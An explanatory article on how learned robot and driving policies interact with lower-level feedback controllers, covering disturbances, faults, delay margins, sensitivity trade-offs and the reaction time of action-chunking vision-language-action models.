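# Feedback, Disturbance Response and Fault Detection in Learned Robot Controllers

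## The parts of a learned robot controller

A robot controller is the software and electronics that turn sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers used to design all of it by hand. In many newer robot arms and vehicles, a neural network called a learned policy does part of the work. It takes in camera images and other readings and outputs the next motion. The policy usually sends short-term targets to an older kind of controller rather than driving the motors itself. The older controller compares these targets with measurements many times a second and adjusts the motors. When something goes wrong mid-movement, the response depends on whether the policy or the older controller measures the change, and how soon.

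In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and training adjusts the policy's network until its outputs match the recorded actions. In reinforcement learning, the robot or a simulated copy tries actions, and training makes those that lead to higher numerical rewards more likely. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large network pretrained on images and text from the web, then trained further to output robot actions from camera images and a written instruction. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to the 2023 model RT-2. A VLA can learn in either way, but most learn from demonstrations, and some then improve through reinforcement learning.

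### A cup, a saucer and five terms

Control engineers call the system under control the plant, as does a glossary from the University of Duisburg-Essen. For a robot arm at a table that has to pick up a cup and set it on a saucer, the plant is the arm, cup, saucer and tabletop together, since the outcome depends on all of them. The plant's state is the set of quantities that, along with later inputs, determine what happens next: joint angles and speeds, the positions of the cup and saucer, and whether the gripper is holding the cup. The arm measures its joint angles directly but has to infer the cup's position from images.

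A disturbance is an outside influence or change that moves the plant away from its expected state, such as when somebody bumps the arm's elbow or slides the cup five centimetres along the table. Whether something counts as a disturbance depends as much on the controller as on the physics. In a water tank example from Lund University lecture slides, the inflow is a control signal if the controller sets it, and a disturbance if the controller can set only the outflow. Similarly, a second arm that shifts the saucer disturbs the first arm, unless one policy commands both.

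A fault is an abnormal condition inside a component, such as a joint sensor that reads two degrees too high or a motor that delivers less torque than commanded. A fault does not always ruin the task, because a weak motor may still lift an empty cup. A failure is either the loss of a required function or a task that ends without reaching its goal, such as when the cup ends up on the floor or beside the saucer. The second meaning comes from robot learning, where papers count unsuccessful attempts, so a high failure rate in one of them does not imply broken hardware. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), uses "failure" only for a permanent interruption of a required function, so a dropped cup would not qualify if the arm could try again.

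### An arm, from camera to motor

*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) describes a typical set-up built around the Franka FR3, a research arm with seven joints and a two-finger gripper. One camera overlooks the workspace and another is mounted on the wrist, each recording 30 colour images a second. The policy, a VLA named π0.5, receives images from both cameras, the seven measured joint angles and the width of the gripper opening. It predicts 32 future actions spaced a fifteenth of a second apart, which cover a little over two seconds of motion. Each action consists of seven target joint angles and a command to open or close the gripper. The next layer determines the motor torques.

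Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, give the rule that this next layer follows on their own FR3, where a policy sends targets 50 times a second and the joint controller runs 1,000 times a second:

$$\tau = K_p(q_{des} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q} + \tau_{ff}$$

Here *q* is the measured joint angle, *q*<sub>des</sub> is the target from the policy, and τ is the torque that the motor should apply. The stiffness *K*<sub>p</sub> acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target. The damping *K*<sub>d</sub> resists speed, which keeps the joint from overshooting. The last term adds torque calculated separately, for instance to support the arm's weight. The target stays fixed between two outputs of the policy while the rule runs about 20 times, each time with a new measurement of the joint. The arm's hardware supports this rate. According to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface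 Overview*, an external computer can send commands and receive joint positions, velocities and torques at 1,000 hertz (times a second).

Several laboratories split control between a slow policy and a fast joint controller, though the rates differ. In *PAKT* (2026) and *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026), the policy runs at about 10 hertz on one computer and joint-level control runs at about 1,000 hertz on another, so a slow neural network calculation does not delay the fast loop. *SAIL* (2025) uses more intermediate steps. One computer interpolates the policy's actions at 100 hertz, another controller calculates the torques needed to move the gripper to the intended pose, and the arm receives torque commands at 500 hertz.

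Large policies are slow because each prediction takes a lot of computation. Kadam and Parsa list about 6 hertz for OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, on a single high-end consumer graphics card, and 1 to 3 hertz for the largest version of RT-2. Robots need new targets tens of times a second, so most current arm policies output a run of future actions, called an action chunk, with each prediction.

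Not all robots use a conventional joint controller. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid whose lowest layer is a neural network with 10 million parameters. The network issues motor commands at 1,000 hertz to track joint targets that arrive at 200 hertz, and Figure says it replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The layers and their rates resemble those of a conventional system, but the stability proof is missing. Takegaki and Arimoto, cited by Bronars and colleagues, proved that an arm controlled by the spring-and-damper rule with gravity compensation settles at its target if left alone. Figure's account offers no comparable proof for the learned layer.

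### A pushed joint and a moved cup

Suppose the arm is reaching for the cup and somebody leans on its elbow. The measured angle moves away from the target, the difference in the rule above grows, and the motor begins to push back within a millisecond or so. With an illustrative stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian, a steady push of 5 newton-metres moves the joint by 0.05 radians, or about three degrees, before the two torques balance. When the person lets go, the joint returns to its target, and the whole response uses no camera images.

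Now suppose that somebody moves the cup without touching the arm. The joints are exactly where the targets put them, so the difference between *q*<sub>des</sub> and *q* is zero and the joint controller has nothing to correct. It will bring the gripper accurately to the cup's old position. A faster or more precise joint controller wouldn't help, because the cup's position is not among its inputs. The policy has to make the correction by receiving a new image and outputting different targets.

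Most arm policies also receive the joint angles, so the policy can respond to a push as well as the joint controller. Bronars and colleagues trained a policy in simulation with random pushes and a reward for staying close to one pose. The arm held its position stiffly even though its joint controller had a low stiffness. With a different reward, the arm yielded softly even though its joint controller was stiff. The joint controller's settings alone therefore do not determine how a robot with a learned policy behaves when someone pushes it.

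All of this assumes that the policy can use the sensor measurements. In the standard definitions, taken here from a Pearson control textbook, an open-loop controller computes its action without measuring the output it controls, while a closed-loop or feedback controller measures that output and uses it in the computation. A learned policy runs open-loop when it carries out planned actions without using any observation made after the plan, and closed-loop when it chooses each action from a fresh observation.

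Many arm policies alternate between the two. The VLA in *PDRVLA* (2026) predicts eight commands and executes all eight before it plans again. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports a set-up that sends a new command 20 times a second but runs the policy only on every eighth step, or 2.5 times a second. New observations arrive on the steps in between, but the policy makes no new predictions from them. In the 0.4 seconds between predictions, a cup sliding at 25 centimetres a second travels 10 centimetres.

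The joint controller keeps running between policy queries. In the simulated experiments of *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026), the default policy moves through eight waypoints, about half a second of motion, before the next query, while a tracking controller keeps the joints on the path between them. During that time, the arm is closed loop with respect to its own joints but open loop with respect to the cup. Whether the robot is using feedback therefore depends on the layer and the quantity in question.

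### The same layers in a car

Driving software was divided into layers well before learned policies were introduced. *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes four layers: a route planner that finds a path across the road map, a behavioural layer that chooses a strategy, a motion planner that computes a feasible short-term trajectory, and a local feedback controller that keeps the car close to that trajectory. A learned planner typically does the work of the behavioural layer and the motion planner.

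*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, adapts the network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and tests the resulting controller in simulators that reconstruct recorded streets. Every tenth of a second, the network receives recent camera frames, the car's own motion and a route. It outputs eight poses covering the next four seconds and an estimate of the vehicle ahead. Hand-written rules keep the path but choose the speed, which is the lowest of three limits: a set speed, the speed the curve ahead permits, and the speed the vehicle in front permits. A tracking controller then steers and brakes to follow the result.

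Much of the safety came from the hand-written layer. Without the limit for the vehicle in front, 76 of 433 test scenes scored zero because of an at-fault front collision, compared with about 15 with the limit in place. A feedback layer can help only if it receives a plan the vehicle can follow. When the network's raw plan went straight to the tracking controller, some plans required harder braking than the brakes could deliver. The controller penalised errors in position but not steering, so it steered to reduce the error, and the car spun in 32 scenes.

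The elbow and the cup have close counterparts in driving. If a gust pushes the car 20 centimetres to the left, the tracking controller measures the offset from the planned path and steers back. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the car is still on its path, so only a new plan can take the pedestrian into account. However, learned planners commonly express the plan relative to the car's current position. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) does this, and its controller applies only the first command of each plan before querying the policy again. The next plan then starts from whatever offset the gust has left, and the network has to correct it. Gao and colleagues trained their network to do this with recovery paths, one of which starts 1.2 metres outside a turn.

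Some driving policies output steering, throttle and brake directly instead of a trajectory. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) contrasts them with planners that output waypoints. Such a policy has no path-tracking layer beneath it, so the network alone must correct for the gust. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), trajectories have become the dominant output, partly because software can check them for collisions or for leaving the road. Other policies fall between these two types. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) examines Alpamayo, a driving VLA that outputs 64 steps of acceleration and path curvature covering 6.4 seconds, which a conversion step turns into a trajectory. In *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*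 (2026), a miniature car's policy sends steering and speed commands at 10 hertz, while a circuit board on the car regulates the speed of each wheel at 100 hertz. The board can compensate for a dragging wheel, but only the policy can correct the car's course if it drifts out of its lane.

Driving researchers also use "open-loop" to describe tests that score a planner's output against recorded drives without using it to move a car. These scores are a weak guide to how well a planner drives. Gao and colleagues compared their planner with one called DrivoR, which scored higher on the recorded-data benchmark NAVSIM, 93.7 to 88.5, but lower in a simulator where the planner's own actions determined its next input, 0.35 to 0.91. Part of the gap in the simulator arose because Gao and colleagues had trained their planner there and selected its final version on the same test scenes.

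### A changed world, a broken part, a bad action

Back at the table, the cup can end up on the floor for quite different reasons.

The world may change during a task, as when somebody moves the saucer while the arm is carrying the cup towards it. All the hardware works, and the policy may well output the right motion once it receives a new image. Recovery depends on how soon that image arrives and whether training covered anything similar.

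If a fault makes a robot arm's shoulder sensor read two degrees too high, the joint controller still drives the *measured* angle to the target, so the true angle settles two degrees too low. With the arm stretched out 70 centimetres, the gripper is then about 2.4 centimetres off. The controller calculates its error from the faulty measurement, so that error is zero. Running the control loop faster doesn't help, because every cycle uses the same faulty sensor. Finding the fault requires a second source of information, such as a camera view of the gripper or a mathematical model of how the arm should be moving. Engineers call the difference between the measurement and the model's value a residual.

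The policy may also output a bad action when nothing has been moved and nothing is broken, such as opening the gripper ten centimetres above the saucer. The joint controller follows that command with only small errors, so an alarm that monitors only the joints would not go off.

Real incidents often mix these. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. A slightly shifted saucer can therefore cause a policy failure, and the policy's first poor action may move the arm into situations even less like those the policy was trained on, where its errors compound. A sensor fault can do the same, because the false joint angle is also an input to the policy. When a cup is dropped, the layer where the problem first becomes visible is therefore often not where it started.

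## How feedback reduces the effect of a disturbance

One equation is enough to show most of what feedback does to a disturbance, and where it stops helping. Suppose an arm slides the cup across the table by pushing it with one fingertip. Let *x* be the cup's sideways distance from the intended line in millimetres, *u* the sideways correction from the controller, and *d* the disturbance. From one control step to the next, the error changes according to

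$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + u(t) + d(t)$$

The number *a* describes how an error changes if nothing corrects it. A cup pushed from behind tends to slip further towards whichever side it has started to move, so *a* is above 1 and the plant is unstable. A cup pulled by its handle tends to swing back into line behind the finger, so *a* is below 1 and the plant is stable. The values 1.1 and 0.9 are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

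### One knock and a steady drift

If *a* = 1.1 and a single knock moves the cup 1 mm to the side, the uncorrected error grows to 1.1 mm after one step, 1.21 mm after two and about 10.8 mm after 25. If the controller instead measures *x* and applies *u* = −0.6*x*, the multiplier drops from 1.1 to 0.5. The error then halves at each step and is below a thousandth of a millimetre after ten steps.

The controller required no information about when the knock came or how hard it was. It did not require an accurate value of *a* either, since the error shrinks for any *a* between −0.4 and 1.6. The standard textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) shows the same tolerance in a simulated cruise control. One controller takes a car from 25 to 30 metres a second in about five seconds, whether the car weighs 1,000 or 3,000 kilograms.

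With *a* = 0.9, the error from a single knock shrinks to 0.07 mm after 25 steps even without feedback, and feedback only makes it shrink faster. When a disturbance continues, feedback also reduces the error that remains. If the table slopes so that the cup drifts by the same amount *d* at every step, the error without feedback settles where *x* = 0.9*x* + *d*, which gives *x* = 10*d*. The feedback *u* = −0.4*x* lowers the multiplier from 0.9 to 0.5, so the error settles at 2*d*.

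Some error must remain, because holding the cup against the slope takes a constant push and this controller pushes only when there is an error. A higher gain (the number that multiplies *x*) reduces the remaining error, but never below *d*/2, because a gain high enough to do that would take the multiplier past −1 and make the error grow. The leaned-on elbow in the previous section settled three degrees off its target for the same reason.

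Integral action removes the remaining error. The controller also adds up all past errors and pushes in proportion to the sum, for instance *u* = −0.4*x* − 0.1*z*, where *z* is the running total. As long as any error remains, *z* keeps changing and so does the push. With a drift of 1 mm per step, the error peaks at 1.65 mm on the third step and stays within 0.1 mm of zero from the twelfth. By the end, the sum alone supplies the constant push of −1 mm. But if the weight on the sum is too large (above 0.5 in this example), the cup swings from side to side, farther each time.

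Åström and Murray prove the zero-error result by contradiction. If the error and the control signal both settled at constant values and the error was not zero, the integral term would keep growing, so the control signal could not be constant. The proof does not require a linear plant, but it does require the system to settle. Zero error is not always desirable. For example, an integrator in the elbow's joint controller would keep raising the torque for as long as the person leaned on the elbow.

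### What an old measurement does

So far the controller has used the current value of *x*. Real measurements are older than that, and with a VLA the inference delay, the time the network needs to compute an action, adds to their age. With *a* = 1.1 and a gain of 0.6 as before, but with the correction based on where the cup was one step ago, the error after a 1 mm knock is 1.1, 0.61, 0.01, −0.35 and −0.40 mm over the next five steps. The error overshoots zero but then settles back towards it.

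When the controller uses a measurement that is two steps old, the error rises to 1.21 mm, falls to −1.26 mm on the seventh step and reaches 1.23 mm on the thirteenth. Each correction would be the right size if the cup were still where it was two steps earlier. The oscillation repeats about every 11 steps and grows by roughly 5 per cent each cycle.

| Age of the measurement | Gains that make the error shrink | Result with a gain of 0.6 |
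|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.1 to 2.1 | Halves each step |
| One step | 0.1 to 1.0 | Overshoots, then settles |
| Two steps | 0.1 to 0.59 | Oscillates, grows 0.4% per step |
| Three steps | 0.1 to 0.41 | Oscillates, grows 8% per step |

The lower limit on the gain is 0.1 because the plant is unstable and a weaker correction cannot keep up with the growth. The upper limit falls as the measurements get older. The gain margin, the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop becomes unstable, is 3.5 with current measurements and 1.67 with measurements one step old. Åström and Murray consider a margin of 2 to 5 reasonable, so one step of delay puts this loop below that range.

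The delay margin is the extra delay that would make the loop unstable. The table puts it between one and two steps for a gain of 0.6, and a formula in the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives the exact point:

$$\Delta\tau = \frac{\Delta\phi}{\omega_{cr}}$$

The feedback can be pictured as a wave travelling round the loop, from error to correction and back to error. At the crossover frequency ω<sub>cr</sub>, the wave returns at its original size. The phase margin Δφ is the additional lag that would make it return in step with itself, so that it never dies out. A delay adds lag equal to the delay multiplied by the frequency, so the delay margin is the phase margin divided by the crossover frequency. With a crossover frequency of 0.572 radians per step and a phase margin of 1.124 radians, the delay margin is 1.97 steps. A delay of two steps slightly exceeds this margin, which is why the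 oscillation grew so slowly. A wave at the crossover frequency repeats every 11 steps, as the cup's motion did.

*Adaptive Control* recommends a delay margin of at least one sampling period, with three quarters of a period as the minimum. Halving the gain to 0.3 raises the margin in the example from 1.97 steps to about 4.1, but the error shrinks by only 20 per cent a step instead of 50. A designer who cannot shorten the delay can therefore still get a stable loop by lowering the gain, but the loop will correct errors more slowly.

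Retuning a controller cannot remove the limit on how much delay an unstable plant can tolerate. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) cites a proof that with one real unstable pole *p*, meaning that errors grow as *e*<sup>*pt*</sup>, no linear time-invariant controller can have a delay margin above 2/*p*. Growth of 10 per cent a step corresponds to *p* = 0.095 per step and a limit of about 21 steps. A practical design needs a much shorter delay. Åström and Murray's rule for keeping moderate safety margins is that *p* times the delay should stay below 0.3, which here allows about three steps. A stable plant has no such limit, because it is stable even without control.

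The 2/*p* limit applies to a single controller that has to work at every delay from zero upwards. If the delay is fixed and known, the controller can predict the current position. With a measurement two steps old, it can apply the known multiplier 1.1 twice to the measured position, add the effect of the two corrections it has sent since, and base the new correction on the result. In the example, the error then reaches 1.21 mm, because the controller can't correct a knock before measuring it, and halves at each later step. The prediction depends on the model's accuracy and leaves out anything that disturbed the cup after the measurement.

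### Why suppression at one frequency costs something at another

Disturbances are rarely single knocks or perfectly steady drifts. An arm may have to cope with a slow sag as a motor warms up and a fast vibration from the table, and the same feedback can reduce the first and worsen the second. Engineers describe this with the sensitivity function,

$$S = \frac{1}{1+L}$$

where *L* is the loop transfer function, the factor by which a wave of a given frequency changes in size and timing on one trip round the loop. At each frequency, the magnitude |*S*| is the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without. A value of 0.2 means that feedback removes 80 per cent of the disturbance's effect, and a value above 1 means that it makes things worse.

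In the cup example *L* = *k*/(*z* − *a*), where *k* is the gain and *z* represents the frequency of the disturbance: *z* = 1 for a constant disturbance and *z* = −1 for one that changes sign at every step. With *a* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.4, |*S*| is 0.2 for the constant disturbance, which matches the earlier reduction from 10*d* to 2*d*. It is 1.27 for the alternating disturbance, because the controller pushes left in response to an error that is about to turn left on its own. Feedback reduces disturbances with periods longer than about eight steps and amplifies those with shorter periods.

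Better tuning cannot avoid this. Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, showed that the logarithm of |*S*|, added up over all frequencies, has a fixed total. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, derive the version for controllers that work in steps:

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} \ln|S(e^{j\omega})|\,d\omega = \sum_i \ln|p_i|$$

The sum on the right is over the unstable poles of the open-loop system. The pushed cup has one, at *a*. If the plant and controller are both stable, the sum is zero, so suppression and amplification cancel exactly on a logarithmic scale. If the plant is unstable, the sum is positive and amplification outweighs suppression.

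| Loop | Constant disturbance | Worst frequency | Average of ln \|*S*\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.9, gain 0.4 | × 0.20 | × 1.27 | 0 |
| *a* = 1.1, gain 0.6 | × 0.20 | × 1.40 | 0.095 |
| *a* = 1.1, gain 0.6, one step of delay | × 0.20 | × 2.88 | 0.095 |

(With *a* = 1.1 the error without feedback never settles, so there is nothing to compare with. |*S*| then gives the response to a disturbance added directly to the output.)

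Delay leaves the total unchanged but concentrates the amplification. One step of delay doubles the worst-case amplification, which then occurs for waves between seven and eight steps long. The largest value of |*S*| also measures how close the loop is to instability. Åström and Murray recommend a stability margin of 0.5 to 0.8, which corresponds to a peak |*S*| between 1.25 and 2. A peak of 2.88 is well above that range.

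Åström and Murray give a theoretical exception, a simple continuous-time loop whose feedback suppresses disturbances at every finite frequency. The theorem does not cover this loop because its response fades too slowly as frequency rises. The response of a real machine seldom fades this slowly. Chen notes in *2 principles of feedback design* that motors usually take a torque and produce a speed or an angle, and that their response falls off quickly at high frequencies.

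Stein (1989), in *Respect the Unstable*, compared a control designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. In the printed version of the lecture, Stein (2003) explained that hardware behaves predictably only up to some finite frequency, the available bandwidth. All the dirt has to fit below that frequency, so the designer can't spread it so thinly over very high frequencies that nobody notices.

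Stein's main case was the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its unstable pole was as large as 6 radians per second in some flight conditions, while its bending fuselage and its computers' sampling rate limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. Within these limits, good performance up to 3 radians per second meant a sensitivity peak of at least about 1.75. The best possible phase margin was around 35 degrees, but a military standard required 45. Several design teams had failed to find a controller that met the standard, and the aircraft flew only because it received an exemption. Stein's rule of thumb is that available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole.

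Stein also warned that when motors have limits, feedback stabilises an unstable plant only for errors below a certain size, which matters as much for arms as for aircraft. Suppose the fingertip can correct at most 1 mm per step, and at an error of 10 mm the plant adds 1 mm per step by itself. Beyond 10 mm, the controller cannot recover the cup even at full correction, although it looks stable in every test with small knocks. In Stein's simulation of the X-29 with limits on how fast its control surfaces could move, small commands gave an ordinary response and slightly larger ones made the aircraft diverge.

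### Acting before the error appears

Feedback corrects an error only after it appears. If the controller can measure the disturbance, it can cancel it before it causes an error, which is called feedforward. The last term in the joint controller's rule, the torque that holds up the arm's weight, works this way. The controller calculates the pull of gravity from the joint angles and a model of the arm, so it can apply this torque before the arm sags.

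In the cup example, a camera that measures the table's slope could let the controller subtract an estimate of *d* at every step. If the estimate were perfect, there would be no error. If it is 10 per cent too low and *a* = 0.9, this feedforward correction alone leaves an error of *d* instead of 10*d*, and combining it with the earlier feedback leaves 0.2*d*. With *a* = 1.1, feedforward alone fails because the error keeps growing. If the drift is 1 mm per step, 0.1 mm is left uncancelled each time, the plant multiplies the accumulated error by 1.1 at each step, and after 25 steps the cup is 9.8 mm off.

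Åström and Murray explain that feedforward needs an accurate model because it works by matching two quantities, while feedback can use a rough model because it divides the error by a large number. They recommend combining the two, using feedback for slow disturbances and feedforward for the fast ones that feedback cannot correct. In their simplified car model, for example, a precomputed steering signal changes lanes smoothly in about ten vehicle lengths without feedback. Feedback then only has to correct for gusts and modelling errors.

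That lane change is open-loop control, which is good enough when the model is accurate, the plant is stable and the disturbances are small. How small they must be depends on the sensor, because feedback also responds to measurement noise. Take *a* = 0.9 again, with random disturbances and measurement errors that are independent from step to step. The feedback *u* = −0.4*x* reduces the typical error only if the measurement noise is less than about 4.3 times as large as the disturbances. Above that, responding to the noise adds more error than the feedback removes, so leaving the cup alone works better.

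An unstable plant can also run open-loop for a while. After a 1 mm knock, the cup with *a* = 1.1 takes 17 steps to drift more than 5 mm off its line. If the saucer tolerates 5 mm and the push lasts ten steps, the drift needs no correction. It does need correction if the push is long enough, or the knock large enough, for the drift to exceed 5 mm.

### How much of this applies to a learned policy

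Only part of this theory holds for a neural network in the loop. Bode's integral, the 2/*p* limit and the formula for the delay margin are theorems about linear controllers whose rule never changes. Stein's remark that the trade-off applies to every controller, however it was designed, is also about such controllers. A learned policy has no single gain. It might respond to a 2 mm error exactly like *u* = −0.6*x* because the demonstrations contained many such errors, and do nothing useful at 8 mm because they contained none. Near one cup position, an engineer can shift the cup slightly, measure how much the policy's output changes and treat the ratio as *k*. The calculations above then describe small disturbances around that position. For larger disturbances, they only give an intuitive reason to expect that a policy reacting strongly to old observations will oscillate, and that improving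 the response to one kind of disturbance will worsen the response to another.

The integral-action result carries over more fully because its proof does not assume linearity, but it needs an integrator. A policy that maps only the current image and joint angles to an action keeps no running total of past errors, so it is not guaranteed to remove a steady offset. Stein's point about motor limits also carries over, because an error that the strongest available correction cannot stop will keep growing whether a formula or a network chose that correction. The nonlinear counterpart of a multiplier below 1 is incremental stability, the property that slightly different trajectories converge.

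The small gain theorem, as Åström and Murray state it, does cover nonlinear controllers. It applies to two stable systems connected in a loop. Each system's gain is the largest factor by which it can magnify any signal. If the product of the two gains is below 1, the loop is stable, regardless of how either system works internally. For the stable cup with *a* = 0.9, the plant's gain is 10, so the theorem guarantees stability if the policy's corrections always stay below a tenth of the error. A linear controller can go up to 1.9 times the error before the loop becomes unstable. The guarantee therefore excludes nearly all useful feedback, including the gain of 0.4 used above. It also does not apply to the pushed cup, because the theorem requires a stable plant.

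## The delay before a learned policy responds

The cup example used a fixed measurement age. When a policy outputs actions in chunks, the age grows with each action in a chunk, because the policy computes the whole chunk from the same images.

In a typical cycle, the robot takes camera images and reads its joint angles. The network then computes a chunk of actions, for example 50 joint targets, and places them in a queue, from which the joint controller takes one every 20 milliseconds. After a set number of actions, the robot takes new images, and when the new chunk is ready, it replaces what is left of the old one. The execution interval is the number of actions the robot carries out, or the time that passes, before the policy receives a new observation. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) used 50-action chunks with the VLA π0.5 and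 normally executed 25 actions from each.

### How long a disturbance can go unanswered

Reaction time is the time from a disturbance to the first action that takes it into account. Suppose the arm keeps moving while the network computes. The robot takes images every *T*<sub>e</sub> seconds (the execution interval), and the first action based on them runs *T*<sub>d</sub> seconds later (the inference delay). If somebody moves the cup just after the cameras have taken an image, the change first appears in the next image, so the worst case is

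$$T_{\text{worst}} = T_e + T_d$$

If the cup moves just before an image is taken, the reaction takes only *T*<sub>d</sub>. When the cup moves at a random moment, the next image comes *T*<sub>e</sub>/2 later on average, so the average reaction time is *T*<sub>e</sub>/2 + *T*<sub>d</sub>.

At 50 actions a second, an interval of 25 actions lasts 0.5 seconds. With an inference delay of 0.1 seconds, the policy takes up to 0.6 seconds to react, and 0.35 seconds on average. A hand moving at 0.5 metres a second travels up to 0.3 metres in that time. *Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) gives the same limit in control steps. With a delay of *d* steps and an interval of *e* steps, an action can be based on an observation up to *d* + *e* steps old.

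If the arm instead stops while the network computes, the time between images grows to *T*<sub>e</sub> + *T*<sub>d</sub>. The worst case in the example rises to 0.7 seconds and the average to 0.4.

Sendai and colleagues note that the interval can't be made shorter than the delay, because a computer that handles one chunk at a time must finish each chunk before starting the next. The worst-case response time is therefore at least twice the delay, or 0.2 seconds here. These figures leave out the camera's delay and the time the arm needs to change direction.

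In *RAVEL*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) separately varied the delay and the interval between image updates in a simulator with moving objects. With both at two control steps, the policy succeeded in 46.9 per cent of 450 episodes. Raising the delay alone to eight steps cut success to 31.1 per cent, while raising the interval alone to eight steps cut it to 38.2 per cent. The formula for average reaction time predicts this order, since six extra steps of delay add six steps to the average and six extra steps of interval add three.

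### Measured delays

Published delays for current VLAs range from under 0.1 to about 0.4 seconds. The table includes a measurement by Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, and a figure for OpenVLA that Black and colleagues cite from earlier work.

| Model | Graphics card | Inference delay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, network only | RTX 4090 | 76 ms | Black and colleagues |
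| π0.5, PyTorch software | RTX 4090 | 273 ms | Chen, Yu and colleagues |
| X-VLA, PyTorch software | RTX 4090 | 143 ms | Chen, Yu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA, optimised for speed | A100 | 321 ms | Black and colleagues |
| SmolVLA | RTX 3090 | 405 ms | Agouzoul |

The two figures for π0.5 differ by a factor of 3.6 on the same type of card, so software and settings matter greatly. Model size is a poor guide to speed. SmolVLA, with about 450 million parameters, a fraction of π0.5's, was the slowest in the table, though it ran on an older card.

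The time on the graphics card is only part of the delay. In Black and colleagues' full system, sending data over a local network, resizing images and running their own algorithm brought the total to 109 milliseconds for a fixed robot and 139 for a mobile one. Agouzoul estimates that π0 running on a slow cloud server over a 4G connection would take about 273 milliseconds, but did not measure this.

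### Computing while the arm moves

Many systems execute chunks synchronously, so the arm stops while the network computes. These pauses lengthen the reaction time and make the motion unlike the demonstrations. In asynchronous execution, the network computes the next chunk while the arm carries out the current one.

With asynchronous execution, the new chunk may not fit the old one. Black and colleagues give the example of an arm approaching an obstacle, where the old chunk goes over it and the new one goes under it. Switching halfway produces a violent jump, and averaging the two plans can steer the arm into the obstacle. When they added 100 milliseconds of delay on their real robots, averaging caused oscillations strong enough to trigger the protective stop.

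Their own method, real-time chunking (RTC), makes each new chunk continue the old one. π0.5 generates a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them in five steps, and RTC intervenes in that refinement:

1. When the arm has executed 25 actions since the last computation began, RTC takes the newest observation and removes those 25 actions from the old chunk.
2. It estimates the coming delay as the longest of the last ten delays, about six control steps in their set-up. The next six old actions are certain to run, so RTC freezes them.
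3. At each refinement step, RTC compares the emerging chunk with what is left of the old one and pushes it towards those actions. The push has full weight for the six frozen actions, fades to zero over the next 19 and is absent for the last 25.
4. When the new chunk is ready, the robot switches to it and skips the first six actions, whose time has passed.

Black and colleagues tested RTC in 480 episodes of six two-armed tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match. RTC completed more of each task per unit of time than synchronous execution, and added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds did not slow it down. The researchers did not measure reaction time. By the formula, RTC removes the extra delay caused by stopping the arm, but it reacts slightly more slowly than plain asynchronous execution because its calculations add 21 milliseconds.

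The response may also start out weaker. With the settings above, 19 of the 25 actions that run from each new chunk are still pulled somewhat towards the old plan. The weight of this pull is 0.88 on the first action and drops below half within 80 milliseconds. If somebody has just moved the cup, the old plan still leads to its previous position. However, RTC makes short intervals more usable. In Black and colleagues' tests in Kinetix, a simulator of two-dimensional throwing, catching and balancing tasks, RTC's success rate kept rising as the interval got shorter. Without such a method, short intervals cause more frequent jumps between chunks, a trade-off that *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) also describes.

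*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) moves this work from run time into training. The network receives the first few correct actions of a demonstration, with the number chosen at random, and learns to produce the rest. On the robot, it instead receives the actions already certain to run. This adds no computing time, and on real robots it was as fast and successful as the original method. It smooths the joins between action chunks and has the same reaction time as plain asynchronous execution. It also doesn't explicitly push new actions towards old ones that the robot could still change. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) restores a softer version of that push to make motion smoother, which again risks weakening the first response.

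*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points to a mismatch that smoother joins alone do not remove. The opening actions of a new chunk never run, because the arm is still carrying out the old chunk. The paper's training method leaves a varying number of opening actions out of the error it minimises, so the network learns to make the remaining actions work after a different opening. This also adds no delay, and it doesn't make the robot react sooner.

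### Newer inputs for the same chunk

VLASH, as Agouzoul describes it, corrects for the arm's own motion during the delay. The actions that the robot will carry out while the network computes are already known, so VLASH adds them to the current joint positions and gives the network the predicted result. An arm moving at 0.5 metres a second travels five centimetres in 0.1 seconds, and VLASH lets the new chunk start from where the arm will be after that movement. VLASH does not update the images. If somebody moves a cup after the image was taken, the network still sees it in its old place, and the worst-case reaction time remains *T*<sub>e</sub> + *T*<sub>d</sub>.

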